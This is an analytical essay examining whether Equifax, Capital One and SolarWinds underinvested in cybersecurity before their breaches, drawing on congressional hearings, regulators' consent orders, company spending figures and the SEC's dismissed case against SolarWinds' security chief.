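In March 2017 the Department of Homeland Security publicly warned that some versions of Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building web applications, had a serious flaw that was easy to exploit. Equifax ran one of those versions on the website where consumers dispute errors in their credit files. The attackers used the flaw to get in on 13 May, two months after the warning, and Equifax did not notice them until 29 July, eleven weeks later.

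Equifax had received the warning. In the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Examining Private Sector Data Breaches* (2019), the record of a hearing with Equifax's new chief executive, Mark Begor, senators described what went wrong inside the company:

- Equifax left individual developers to patch the software they used, meaning to install the supplier's corrections. It emailed the warning to a list that omitted the people in charge of its applications, and the one developer who used Struts did not hear of it.
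- Staff put the flaw on the agenda of security meetings in March and April, which senior managers did not regularly attend.
- Repeated scans of the network missed the vulnerable version.
- Equifax had let security certificates expire, some of them as much as eight months earlier. Monitoring tools need a valid certificate to read encrypted traffic, so the company could not see what the intruders were sending. It discovered them on the day it set about replacing the certificates.

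Renewing a certificate or correcting an email list costs almost nothing. Better scanning costs more, but still very little beside $1.25 billion.

### What Equifax knew by 2015

An internal audit in 2015 found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities of medium severity or worse on Equifax's systems, many of them unpatched for over 90 days. It also found that the company had no complete inventory of its systems, which made new flaws harder to locate. Senator Tom Carper asked Begor why nobody had done a follow-up audit. Begor, who had joined in April 2018, replied mainly by describing what had changed since.

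The auditors had identified the weak process that later left the Struts flaw unpatched, although they could not have named the flaw itself, which became public two years later. The weak process meets Wigmore's test because it was a danger that an owner using reasonable diligence could have known about. The company's former chief information officer told investigators that patching was a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him.

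Equifax's new security chief, Jamil Farshchi, disputed one part of this account. He said the company did have an inventory, though an incomplete one, and that firms normally track components like Struts in a separate source code repository. When Senator Rob Portman pressed him, he agreed that having Struts in the inventory staff were reviewing "would have helped".

The House investigators also blamed the way Equifax had grown. Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018) reported that the company's security had not kept pace with its aggressive growth strategy and that it lacked clear lines of authority. The growth had also left it with a complex set of computer systems, according to the National Law Review's *House Committee Staff Report Finds Equifax Data Breach Entirely Preventable*. These problems are much more expensive to fix than an expired certificate,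 and they are the best argument for counting the cost of rebuilding the company's technology as security spending.

The House staff's phrase "entirely preventable" is a little too strong. Patching Struts would have stopped this attack, but Equifax now attributes the breach to an arm of the Chinese military, which might well have looked for another way in. The evidence also has gaps. The House Oversight Committee reviewed more than 122,000 pages of documents but transcribed interviews with only three former employees who had worked directly on IT. The Senate investigators never saw the chat messages in which Equifax's security team discussed the discovery of the breach, because the company did not start archiving them until 15 September 2017. Still, the House report, written by Republican staff, and the bipartisan Senate report agree on the main failures.

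Equifax's two main competitors, TransUnion and Experian, held the same kind of data and faced the same flaw. According to Carper, both quickly found and fixed it, and neither had announced a breach. This is good evidence that Equifax could have learned of its exposure without spending much. Carper gave no figures for the competitors' security spending, so the comparison does not show that they had larger budgets.

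A rough calculation shows how little risk reduction would have justified more effort. By March 2019 Equifax had spent more than $80 million on helping affected consumers, which was only part of what the breach cost it. Suppose a follow-up audit and the repairs it prompted would have cost $2 million (an invented figure). They would have paid for themselves if they cut the chance of an $80 million loss by

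$2 million ÷ $80 million = 2.5 percentage points.

Equifax had thousands of unpatched flaws and a known gap in its inventory, so a reduction of that size seems easy to achieve. Equifax therefore probably underinvested by its own private standard, at least in this inexpensive work.

### From $45.7 million to $3 billion

The figures for Equifax's spending after the breach cover different periods and different kinds of work.

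| Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $45.7 million | First quarter of 2018 | IT and data security |
| About $200 million | Roughly the first year after the breach | Security, in the company's description |
| $1.25 billion | 2018 to 2020, as planned | Increase in technology and security spending |
| $1.5 billion | Three years, as reported in 2021 | Increase in technology and security spending, including a move to the cloud |
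| About $3 billion | Whole programme, as reported in 2026 | Security and technology, including the "Equifax Cloud" |

The first two amounts are consistent, since $45.7 million a quarter comes to about $183 million a year. Some of that money probably went to one-time emergency repairs. The third figure is much larger because it covers three years of spending on technology of every kind, an average of about $417 million a year.

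The increase from $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion looks like $250 million of extra spending, or 20 percent more than planned, because the company described both amounts as incremental. Equifax (2021) called the $1.5 billion the largest investment in its 122-year history. The $3 billion figure is harder to interpret because Equifax (2026) gave it as the size of the whole "security and technology transformation" and did not call it incremental, so it may include work that the company would have done anyway.

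Two smaller amounts do not belong in any of these totals. The $80 million for affected consumers is a breach cost. Begor also announced more than $50 million to make the company easier to reach online and by telephone, which is customer service.

### The budget before the breach

The increase means little without the budget it was added to. Begor's 2019 testimony allows two estimates of that budget, and they disagree. On one of his figures, Equifax would spend about $1 billion a year on technology and security in total, or $3 billion over the three years. Taking away the new money leaves the earlier level:

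($3 billion − $1.25 billion) ÷ 3 = $0.58 billion a year.

The new money would then be a rise of about 70 percent. But Begor also told the senators that the $1.25 billion was an increase of 50 percent. If so, the old budget for three years was $2.5 billion, and

$2.5 billion ÷ 3 = $0.83 billion a year.

That figure would put the new total at $1.25 billion a year, which would not normally be rounded to $1 billion. Begor may have been counting different things on the two occasions. Either way, combined spending on technology and security rose by between 50 and 70 percent.

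Equifax did not say how much of the rise was for security, but its other figures give rough limits. If the $200 million was all new security spending and continued at that rate for three years, the total would be $600 million, or 48 percent of the $1.25 billion. This is probably too high, because the company must have spent something on security before the breach.

A low estimate starts from Begor's statement that Equifax had doubled its security team. If a tenth of the old technology and security budget went to security (an assumption, since Begor did not give the share), security cost between $58 million and $83 million a year. Doubling that would add $175 million to $250 million over three years, which is 14 to 20 percent of the increase. Security's share of the increase could therefore plausibly be anywhere from a seventh to a half.

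The hiring figures fit within this range. Equifax had about 10,000 employees at the start of 2018 and added close to 1,000 that year, all in security and technology. Even if all the new hires worked on security, at an assumed $150,000 each they would cost $150 million a year, or 36 percent of the yearly increase.

Counting only security jobs and tools leaves out some spending that improved security. If Equifax replaced an old system that nobody could patch reliably, it improved security even if it recorded the spending as technology. But the new systems also helped the company sell more. Begor called the security programme, built into the new cloud systems, a "critical factor" in Equifax's record business results in 2020 and early 2021. Equifax might have paid for much of that work even without the breach, which may have changed only when the work started.

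### The $1 billion settlement

Part of the spending was compulsory, because a 2019 settlement required Equifax to spend at least $1 billion on data security over five years. This amount is not comparable with the $1.25 billion, so the $250 million difference between them does not measure voluntary spending. The settlement covers five years rather than three, and only data security rather than technology in general. It also sets a minimum for total security spending, so money that Equifax was already spending on security before the breach can count towards it.

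The settlement's minimum for security spending averages $200 million a year, about what Equifax said it spent on security in the first year after the breach, so the settlement probably did more to keep the budget from falling than to raise it. That could still matter a good deal if Analysys Mason is right that attention and money usually decline in the years after an attack.

Suppose Equifax had spent $80 million a year on security before the breach and would have returned to that level without the settlement. The settlement's minimum then compelled it to spend an extra $120 million a year. Even if the minimum had applied throughout 2019 and 2020, the compelled spending would total $240 million, or 19 percent of the $1.25 billion programme. The share would be smaller if Equifax had meant to keep spending more than $80 million a year anyway.

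The order of events also suggests that the settlement did not cause most of the programme. Begor described the $1.25 billion to the Senate in March 2019, when the company was still fighting consumers' lawsuits, though he may have expected a settlement. Senator Josh Hawley, a former attorney general of Missouri, said that he and 43 other attorneys general had started a joint action after the breach was announced. A company in that position has good reason to start spending before anyone orders it to, because a large programme already under way helps in negotiations.

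There was also a strong case for requiring Equifax to spend on security. Carper pointed out that people cannot keep their information away from Equifax, whereas shoppers who lose trust in a retailer can go elsewhere. Equifax therefore had less to fear from angry consumers than Target did.

Equifax's own losses were also a poor measure of the harm. Begor testified that there was no evidence that anyone had sold the data or that identity theft had increased as a result. Senator Kamala Harris replied that a foreign power could use the data to target American officials and intelligence staff, a harm that would fall almost entirely on others rather than Equifax.

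### Was the old programme "well funded and staffed"?

Begor told the senators that, as he understood it, the company's security programme before the attack had been "well funded and staffed" and had strong safeguards. He had not been at the company then, and pending lawsuits gave him a reason to defend the old programme. Later in the hearing he conceded that the earlier controls "clearly were not strong enough".

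The investigators' findings contradict his claim about safeguards more directly than his claim about money. Expired certificates, a missing follow-up audit and meetings that managers skipped are management failures that can happen even in a well-funded department. None of the senators described anyone refusing a request for money. The 2015 audit also shows that Equifax could find its weaknesses, but its managers did not make sure that anyone fixed them.

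Begor's decision to double the security team is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old team was large enough. Equifax may have decided that attackers were more capable than it had thought, which would be a rational response to new information. It may also have wanted to reassure customers, many of whom were auditing its security themselves. The simplest explanation is that the old team could not keep up with the patches. Equifax also replaced about two-thirds of the people in its technology and security organisation, which suggests that its new leaders thought more staff alone would not be enough. They doubled the audit team too, and added IT specialists to what had been a group of financial auditors.

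Equifax doubled its security team, which is some evidence that the team had been too small. The $1.25 billion is much weaker evidence, because so much of it paid for things other than security.

### Results by 2025

When Equifax announced its 2025 security report in March 2026, it said the $3 billion programme was "principally complete". It also reported a score of 4.4 on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework and said it had beaten all major industry benchmarks for the sixth year running.

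Equifax did not name the firm that gave the score, but described it as a leading research and advisory firm. Such scores measure how well developed a company's security practices are, not how many attacks get through. Begor had told the senators in 2019 that outside firms, regulators and customers all examined Equifax's security, but he did not give their findings.

Equifax also reported that it detected threats in less than a minute on average, compared with the eleven weeks it took in 2017. But such an average includes only threats the company has found. An average calculated in June 2017 would have left out the intruders already inside Equifax's network.

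## Why did Capital One's breach lead to orders about management more than about money?

In August 2020 two federal regulators ordered Capital One to change how it assessed technology risks, tested its defences and followed up on known problems. One also fined the bank $80 million. Neither announced a minimum level of security spending, and the published findings concern planning, auditing and follow-up, not a shortage of money. Capital One had already said it would pay for extra security out of its existing budget, so it announced no spending programme like Target's or Equifax's.

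### The theft

On 22 and 23 March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon Web Services employee, copied data on about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada from Capital One's cloud storage. The bank had misconfigured a firewall, and Thompson apparently used the gap to trick a cloud system into revealing credentials for the customer records, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by Gizmodo. A jury convicted her in 2022 of wire fraud and five counts of unauthorized access, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

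Some of the bank's earlier security work did limit the loss. Encryption didn't protect the data, because the intruder's access also let her decrypt it. But Capital One had replaced most Social Security and account numbers with coded stand-ins, a method called tokenization, and protected those with separate keys. Capital One said in July 2019 that more than 99 percent of the Social Security numbers had stayed safe. About 140,000 were exposed, and in January 2021 the bank found about 4,700 more.

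The bank did not discover the theft for almost four months. On 17 July, an outsider who had seen Thompson's posts about the flaw reported it through the bank's channel for such tips. Prosecutors believed they had recovered all the data and found no evidence of fraud, so the known harm to customers was small for a breach of this size. This was due more to Thompson's behaviour than to the bank's monitoring, since a quieter thief might have kept the data much longer.

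### Incident costs and security spending

In its annual report for 2019, Capital One recorded $72 million of expenses for the incident and $34 million of insurance recoveries. The net cost of $38 million was about half a percent of that year's pre-tax profit. The bank expected the total to be near $100 million, the low end of its original forecast, with some of the costs falling after 2019. Capital One reported that the net expense was down to $6 million by the last quarter of 2020. The breach's costs also included a class-action settlement, which a federal court preliminarily approved in February 2022.

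Only some of the technology costs in the $72 million could count as security spending, and the bank did not say how large those costs were.

The bank expected to absorb further security spending within its existing guidance on the operating efficiency ratio, which is operating expense divided by revenue. In 2019 the ratio was

$13.2 billion ÷ $28.6 billion = 46.2 percent,

and the bank had told investors to expect 42 percent in 2021. If revenue had stayed the same, reaching 42 percent would have meant cutting $1.2 billion of operating expense. An extra $100 million for security would have raised the ratio by about 0.35 percentage points, which the bank would have had to win back elsewhere.

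This guidance limited the bank's total expenses, so the security team's budget could still have jumped if the bank spent less on other projects. Revenue growth could also have hidden an increase, because expenses can rise with revenue without raising the ratio.

Capital One's accounts don't show whether security spending jumped after the breach, because they have no line for security. Spending on communications and data processing rose by $30 million in 2019, to $1.29 billion. Pay and benefits rose by $661 million, but the bank had also added about 4,300 employees of all kinds. Capital One gave no figure for its security budget before or after the breach.

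### What the regulators found

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks and examines them regularly. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), Capital One began moving its computing to the cloud in about 2015, four years before the theft, without an effective process for assessing the risks. The bank then failed to secure its network, protect against data loss and handle alerts adequately. Its internal auditors missed numerous weaknesses and did not effectively report the ones they found to the board's audit committee. When the auditors did raise some concerns, the board failed to hold managers accountable.

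The finding about 2015 comes closest to showing that the bank could cheaply have learned of the danger. A risk assessment costs little compared with the move it examines, and Capital One had four years to correct a poor one. In the bank's defence, it was ahead of its competitors and had few examples to learn from. CyberScoop described other financial giants as moving cautiously while Capital One expanded its technology staff from 2,500 in 2011 to 9,000. But the lack of examples also gave the bank more reason to assess the risk itself.

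Capital One's configuration may not have been unusually bad, because prosecutors said Thompson might have broken into more than 30 other organisations. But the Journal reported that security experts had warned about the gap for years. Even a common mistake can be cheap to find, and after the breach the bank added a continuous check for this flaw to automated scans it was already running.

The findings also have limits as evidence. The bank neither admitted nor denied them and gave up its right to a hearing, so nobody tested them in court. The OCC wrote them after the theft, when the weak points were easy to see. Because it had supervised Capital One throughout the move to the cloud, it also had some reason to blame the bank rather than its own examiners.

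The OCC (2020) also said in its announcement that Capital One had failed to correct the deficiencies "in a timely manner", which suggests that someone had pointed them out earlier. The order refers to corrections that the OCC required after a 2019 examination, but does not give the month. If the examination came before the March theft, the bank had a specific warning from its own regulator, but if it came afterwards, the examiners may have learned of the problems from the breach. The OCC also did not say whether the auditors' neglected concerns included the firewall.

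Capital One had been slow to fix problems before. In October 2018 the OCC fined it $100 million over its controls against money laundering (OCC, 2018). The OCC cited deficiencies, including poor risk assessment, that it had already listed in a 2015 order. Different staff probably ran those controls, so the fine is weak evidence about the security team but better evidence about how the bank's leaders followed up known problems.

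### What the orders required

The $80 million fine went to the US Treasury, so none of it was spent on security. It equalled about five days of the bank's 2019 profit. The OCC's second order, issued at the same time, was more demanding. It gave Capital One 60 days to write an overall action plan and 90 days to submit six detailed ones. The order's main requirements closely matched the faults.

| Fault the OCC found | What it ordered the bank to do |
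|---|---|
| Poor risk assessment before the move to the cloud | Keep an up-to-date list of threats, and send the regulator a risk assessment before any major technology change |
| Weak controls in the cloud | Protect the edge of the network, locate sensitive data and detect data leaving the bank |
| Internal audit that missed weaknesses | Compare the audit programme with the examiners' concerns, and assess the auditors' expertise |
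| A board that did not follow up | Make managers explain late repairs, and set up a committee, mostly of outside directors, to review progress every quarter |

The rule about technology changes may have been the most expensive of these. Once the bank had submitted its risk assessment plan, it could not start a major project until the regulator had received the paperwork. Delaying projects costs a bank money that does not appear in its security budget.

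The orders must have forced Capital One to spend some money, since somebody had to write the plans and carry them out. But Capital One had already adopted four action plans, and the OCC let it use them to meet the new requirements where they overlapped. The OCC also noted that the bank had begun the repairs and committed resources to them. It is therefore unclear how much of the work Capital One would have done without the orders.

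The Federal Reserve, which supervises the bank's parent company, ordered improvements in risk management, governance and controls (Federal Reserve, 2020). It gave the company's board 90 days to submit a written plan and imposed no fine, Banking Dive reported.

Equifax's settlement, by contrast, set a minimum for security spending. The difference may have more to do with the authorities than with the two companies. Bank regulators act against "unsafe or unsound practices", and their examiners can inspect the work on site. Outsiders who cannot do that may prefer a spending minimum because it is easier to verify. The OCC might well have written the same kind of order for a bank whose budget was too small, so the fact that its order doesn't mention money is only weak evidence that Capital One's budget was adequate.

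The OCC ended its order on 31 August 2022 after concluding that the bank's safety and soundness no longer required it. The Federal Reserve (2023) ended its order on 5 July 2023. The regulators were evidently satisfied with the repairs, but they did not publish test results or say what the work had cost.

### Too little money, or money badly used?

A firm can spend too little on security, or it can get less protection than its budget could have bought. Some firms have both problems, but the problems need different remedies, and a larger budget may do little about the second.

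Press accounts of Capital One before the breach mostly describe the second problem. In late 2017 the bank bought software from Endgame to help it detect intruders better. One person told the Journal that the bank still had not finished installing the software more than a year later. Someone had raised the delay with the security chief, Michael Johnson, and with the internal auditors, but the Journal could not establish how they responded.

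Suppose such software cost $3 million a year, installing it took another $500,000 of staff time, and it would prevent $6 million a year in expected losses once it was running (all three figures are invented). Until it was installed, the bank would be paying $3 million a year for nothing. Buying a second product for another $3 million would look like a stronger commitment to security, but it would achieve nothing if it also sat uninstalled. Moving $500,000 from a less useful project to finish the installation would be worth far more and would not change the total budget.

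Staff turnover can also weaken a security team without any cut in its budget. About a third of Capital One's cybersecurity unit left in 2018, according to Computing's *Capital One management was alerted by staff of multiple security issues*, which also drew on the Journal's report. If a team of 300 loses 100 people in a year, and each post takes six months to fill, the team loses 50 person-years of work, or a sixth of its capacity. Its approved budget would stay the same, and its actual spending might fall.

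Computing reported that many employees disliked Johnson's management style. He had joined from the federal government in 2017. Capital One later replaced him as security chief, which fits the view that the problem was how he ran the unit. But companies often replace a security chief after a breach to reassure the public, whether or not the chief was at fault.

Money may still have been part of the problem. Members of the security team thought that understaffing had led the bank to neglect routine measures, and some complained that it was slow to fix flaws in its firewalls. According to Benzinga's *Capital One Cyberbreach A Result Of High Turnover*, staff told executives about the understaffing, and the issue reached the board. The budget was at least partly to blame if directors had refused to pay for more posts, but management was at fault if they had approved posts that the unit could not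 fill or keep filled. It is unclear from the published accounts which happened.

All these details come from unnamed people in a single newspaper report, which other outlets repeated, and people who have left an employer unhappily may exaggerate its faults. The bank's spokespeople replied that it had "invested heavily in cybersecurity". That may be true, but most of the complaints were about what the bank did with the money. The OCC's later findings about weak controls and poor follow-up make the staff's account more credible, although the regulator did not mention turnover or Endgame.

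Capital One's case therefore weakens the argument that spending after a breach shows whether a company had underinvested in security. The lack of an announced jump does not show that the bank had been careful, because the main evidence of neglect is that it did a risk assessment badly, did not follow up warnings and possibly did not install some software. If Capital One had announced $300 million of new security spending in July 2019, outsiders would probably have concluded that its old budget was too small, but the announcement would not have proved it. The bank could have spent the whole amount and still had nobody making sure that managers fixed what the auditors found.

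## What did SolarWinds rebuild after 2020, and what did the case against its security chief establish?

SolarWinds expected the attack to add $20 million to $25 million to its costs in 2021, about 2 percent of its yearly revenue, including insurance and professional fees. It also rebuilt the system that turns its programmers' code into finished software, which the attackers had compromised. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American public companies tell investors, later accused SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, of hiding weaknesses they knew about. The case ended in November 2025 without a trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

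### Hostile code inside an update

A build system is the set of machines and tools that turns the source code programmers write into the product customers install. The attackers got into SolarWinds' build system and added hostile code to Orion, its network monitoring product, between March and June 2020, according to CRN's *SolarWinds To Spend Up To $25M On Security Following Attack* (2021). SolarWinds sent out the altered product as an ordinary update, so the customers who received the hostile code were those who installed updates promptly, as security advisers usually recommend.

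The code gave the attackers a way into nearly 18,000 customers' networks, but they spied on fewer than one hundred, according to Vanian (2021) in *SolarWinds tries to rebuild its reputation a year after its huge hack*. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* reported that the victims included dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies. Unlike the thieves at Target, Equifax and Capital One, who wanted records those companies held, SolarWinds' attackers mainly wanted its customers' secrets, so much of the harm fell on outsiders.

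### The extra $20 million to $25 million

Finance chief Barton Kalsu gave investors the figure in February 2021. He said it combined new security initiatives with higher insurance costs and professional fees, in remarks quoted in *Massive SolarWinds Hack Prompts Up to $25 Million in New Security Costs* (Gately, 2021). He did not say how much each accounted for. The figure is easier to interpret than Equifax's $3 billion because it was an increase in spending, but only part of it paid for security.

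SolarWinds could easily afford the increase. Its revenue was $1.02 billion in 2020, including $265.3 million in the fourth quarter, so the year's increase equalled seven to nine days of sales.

The company reported most of the direct costs of the breach separately. SolarWinds (2021) defined these "Cyber Incident costs" as spending on investigation, repairs, lawyers and free consulting for customers, minus insurance payments. In its preliminary results for the first quarter of 2021, the company estimated them at $18 million to $19 million, nearly as much as the planned increase for the whole year. Kalsu's total also included professional fees that rose because of the attack, so some fees may appear in both figures.

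The new chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, later gave an estimate that seems much larger. In December 2021 he told Vanian that changes to software development and related IT processes had raised the company's expenses by 10 to 15 percent. In the last quarter of 2020 SolarWinds' running costs were about $138 million, leaving out items such as interest, tax and staff share awards. If he meant 10 to 15 percent of all those costs, the increase was

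0.10 × $138 million × 4 = $55 million a year

at the low end and $83 million at the high end, more than twice Kalsu's forecast. But Ramakrishna may have meant only the cost of development and IT. On a development and IT budget of $180 million (an invented figure), the rise would be $18 million to $27 million, which is close to the forecast.

The customers' clean-up costs are harder to add up because each organisation paid its own staff and consultants, but they probably far exceeded SolarWinds' $25 million in extra spending. That sum divided among 18,000 customers is about $1,400 each, which would pay a security specialist on $150,000 a year for two or three days. Many customers must have spent longer than that just checking whether anyone had used the hostile code against them. The hundred or so customers that the attackers chose to target would have matched the $25 million if they spent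 $250,000 each, and they included federal agencies that had to search large networks for Russian spies.

### Secure by Design

In January 2021 SolarWinds started a programme called Secure by Design. Gately reported that it covered three areas, and SolarWinds' *Secure by Design* gives more detail on the first two:

1. Internal systems. The company upgraded the software that protects its computers and stops data leaving them. It limited each employee's access to what the job required, and set up "red teams", staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses.
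2. The build system. SolarWinds designed a new one that builds each product several times in separate environments.
3. The products. The company planned to fix flaws found by outside scanners and test attacks, make secure settings the default and remove code that Microsoft no longer supported. It also paid outside researchers tens of thousands of dollars for reporting flaws.

The second part was the most direct response to the attack. According to Vanian, SolarWinds now makes three versions of each new product, each with its own security checks and access permissions. The build environments are also temporary, so an intruder cannot stay in one and wait for the next product. Three builds from the same source code should match, so a difference between them may be a sign that someone tampered with one.

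The protection depends on how separate the environments really are. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance of corrupting any one of them unnoticed. If the three are fully independent, the chance of corrupting them all is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. If one administrator's login opens all three, the chance is still close to 10 percent. Comparing the builds would also miss hostile code that someone had slipped into the source code, because every build would contain it.

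SolarWinds told its users that throughout 2021 it would put security improvements ahead of new features. This may have been one of the programme's larger costs, though little of it would show up as security spending. If 100 engineers spend half a year fixing flaws instead of adding features, the total budget stays the same, but products arrive later and the company may lose sales. The $20 million to $25 million could therefore understate how much more effort SolarWinds put into security, even though it overstates the new security spending by including insurance and fees.

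Brown remained security chief and helped lead the programme, and Vanian reported that the company gave him more authority and resources. Ramakrishna became chief executive in January 2021, but the breach did not prompt the change. SolarWinds had already announced that his predecessor would leave, and Ramakrishna said he learned of the attack a few days after the company named him. He had previously run a security company, Pulse Secure, so the directors may have wanted someone with that background regardless of the breach.

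SolarWinds says its red teams and test attacks show that Secure by Design works. This is some evidence, but the company runs the programme itself and has products to sell. Customers seem to have been satisfied, since Ramakrishna said in December 2021 that renewal rates were almost back to their old levels. Revenue in the latest quarter was only 1.9 percent lower than a year before.

### Was the old security normal for the industry?

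In February 2021, within two months of taking over, Ramakrishna told investors that SolarWinds' security practices and tools were "consistent with what is practiced in the industry". He said the investigation had found nothing peculiar to the company that explained the attack. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) similarly cites "common development practices in the industry" as a reason for other firms to learn from the attack.

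He may well have been right, but he also had strong reasons to say it, because customers were deciding whether to renew and lawsuits were likely. Even if SolarWinds matched its competitors, its security could still have been inadequate. Most of the executives Moore and colleagues interviewed thought their peers spent too little. An ordinary level of security may also be too low for a company whose software monitors thousands of other organisations' networks, since a single intrusion can endanger all of them.

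SolarWinds also cites independent experts who think it nearly impossible for any one company to stop an attack by a well-funded state. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that the breach proves neglect, but it is hard to reconcile with Ramakrishna telling Vanian that he believed the new methods made a similar attack much less likely. If he was right, they would probably have helped in 2019 too, and SolarWinds could have afforded them. The remaining question is whether anyone at the company had good reason to pay for them then.

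### The SEC's accusations

The SEC's case is the main public source on what SolarWinds' staff knew. On 30 October 2023, the SEC (2023) charged the company and Brown, its security chief, with defrauding investors from the company's stock market listing in October 2018 until it announced the attack. The SEC alleged that they overstated the company's security and disclosed only generic risks while knowing of specific weaknesses. Shareholders separately sued the directors over their oversight of security.

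The SEC quoted internal documents from before the attack became known:

- In 2018 an engineer's presentation described the company's remote access set-up as "not very secure". It warned that someone who exploited it "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late".
- In October 2018 Brown wrote that the state of security left the company's critical assets "very vulnerable". The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleged that he had thought so for more than a year.
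- In 2019 Brown described access to critical systems and data as "inappropriate".
- In June 2020, while investigating an attack on a customer, Brown found it "very concerning" that the attacker might want to use Orion in larger attacks, because "our backends are not that resilient".
- In September 2020 an internal document complained that engineers could not keep up with the security problems staff were finding.

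The SEC alleged that Brown knew of the problems but didn't fix them and, at times, didn't escalate them far enough within the company. It sought financial penalties against both defendants and an order barring Brown from serving as a company officer or director.

### The 2024 ruling and the end of the case

SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request generally assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. On 18 July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the claims, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* (2024). Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* summarizes his decisions on each group of claims.

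| What the SEC claimed | What the judge decided |
|---|---|
| The "Security Statement" on the company's website was false | The claim could go forward |
| Other public statements before the attack were misleading | Dismissed |
| The company's December 2020 reports of the attack were misleading | Dismissed; the reports were not misleading |
| Weak security broke the law on internal accounting controls | Dismissed; the law does not cover security controls |
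| The company lacked proper procedures for disclosing problems | Dismissed |

The decision on accounting controls matters most for the question of underinvestment. The law requires companies to keep accounting controls that allow access to assets only as management has authorised. The SEC argued that this included controls on access to SolarWinds' computer systems. The defendants replied that the SEC was ignoring the word "accounting", and the judge agreed (Holland & Knight, 2024). If the SEC had won, it could have sued companies for weak security. After the ruling, its case against SolarWinds depended on whether the company had described its security truthfully.

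The judge also found that the SEC had alleged enough to support its claim that Brown acted with the state of mind fraud requires. The SEC could therefore try to prove fraud, but the judge had not decided whether Brown committed it.

In April 2025 the defendants asked the judge to decide the remaining claim without a trial. They argued that the Security Statement was accurate because the company had put the policies it described into practice, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Reach Settlement in Cybersecurity Case* (2025). The SEC objected in June, complaining of a defendant "disclaiming his own incriminating words as 'hyperbole'" and arguing that a jury should decide whether the disclaimer was credible, as MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025) reported. On 2 July the two sides told the court they had agreed in principle to settle.

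They never announced its terms, and on 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case instead. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), confirms that the case was dismissed "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot bring the same claims again. The notice describes the decision as an exercise of discretion that does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on any other case. Under the SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side paid the other's costs. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) noted that the stipulation did not address what might have changed since July.

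### Do the internal warnings show underinvestment?

The dismissal does not show whether SolarWinds underinvested in security. Even a trial might not have settled that question, because the surviving claim was about whether the company had misled investors about its security. A company that admits to spending far too little has not deceived its investors, while exaggerating what the money buys can be fraud even if the budget is adequate.

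The internal documents are better evidence of earlier underinvestment than the $20 million to $25 million figure, because staff wrote them before the company knew of the attack. Several people raised concerns over about two years, and Brown was the person best placed to judge. If the quotations are fair, SolarWinds could have learned from its own staff, without an expensive study, that its access controls were weak.

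But the SEC chose these passages from years of communications, and nobody tested them in court. Security staff also have reasons to use alarming language, since they seldom get more money by saying that things are mostly fine. Presentations like Brown's may exist at many companies that have never had a serious breach. The September 2020 document is even weaker evidence, because long lists of unfixed flaws are common in software firms. It also came after the attackers had put their code into Orion, so acting on it could at best have shortened the attack.

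It also matters whether the attackers used the weaknesses that staff had described. The engineer's 2018 warning would count heavily against the company if they had come in through the remote access set-up. A weakness unrelated to the attack would say much less about whether better security would have prevented it. Early reports focused on the password "solarwinds123", which the company blamed on an intern. SolarWinds later determined that the password belonged to an outside supplier's application that did not connect to its systems. If that is right, the careless password played no part in the attack.

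The documents quoted by the SEC also leave out the security budget, and they do not show whether Brown asked for money or was refused it. The SEC alleged that he did not pass on some of the warnings. If so, the executives who set the budget may not have known how bad the problems were. That would still be a failure by the company, since the executives could easily have asked him, but the remedy would be better reporting rather than a larger budget.

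A rough calculation suggests that more security could have served the shareholders too. According to the SEC, SolarWinds' share price fell by about 35 percent by the end of December 2020. In late February 2021 its shares traded at $15.68, which valued the roughly 318 million shares at about $5 billion. If the price was then about a third below its level before the attack, shareholders had lost around $2.5 billion. A programme costing $25 million a year would have paid for itself if it cut the yearly chance of such a loss by

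$25 million ÷ $2.5 billion = 1 percentage point.

This probably overstates the case, because other news may have moved the share price and some of the fall may have been temporary. If the lasting loss was only $500 million, the programme would have had to cut the chance by 5 percentage points a year, and the managers would have had to know the chance was that high. The engineer had warned of "major reputation and financial loss", but the passages the SEC quoted don't include an estimate of how likely it was. SolarWinds probably did underinvest by its own private standard, at least in controlling access to its systems. The evidence is weaker than for Equifax, where auditors had counted the unpatched flaws and two competitors had fixed the one the attackers used.

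### How security chiefs responded

The case alarmed security chiefs because the SEC had charged Brown personally and had used ordinary working documents against him. Latham & Watkins (2025), the law firm that defended SolarWinds and Brown, wrote that the SEC had treated IT staff's discussions of risk "as if they were admissions of fraud" and that this had made security professionals fearful. The firm was not neutral, but the fear is understandable, because an engineer who writes that a system is "not very secure" is usually trying to get it fixed.

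If security staff respond by putting less in writing, managers will hear fewer warnings and may set budgets too low for that reason alone. Outsiders will also find it harder to tell neglect from bad luck after a breach, because written warnings, such as Equifax's damaging 2015 audit, are some of the best evidence they have.

The case could also have had the opposite effect. The SEC criticized Brown partly for not raising problems far enough within the company. A cautious CISO therefore has a reason to send warnings to senior management in writing and keep a copy of any refusal.

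The dismissal has probably reduced the fear, but the SEC left itself free to bring similar cases. The 2024 ruling also let a fraud claim proceed against a CISO who had allegedly promoted false public statements about security. The safest course for a security chief is therefore to check that the company's public statements agree with what its staff are writing. Security chiefs have had more to check since 2023, when the SEC adopted a rule requiring public companies to describe how they manage cyber risk.

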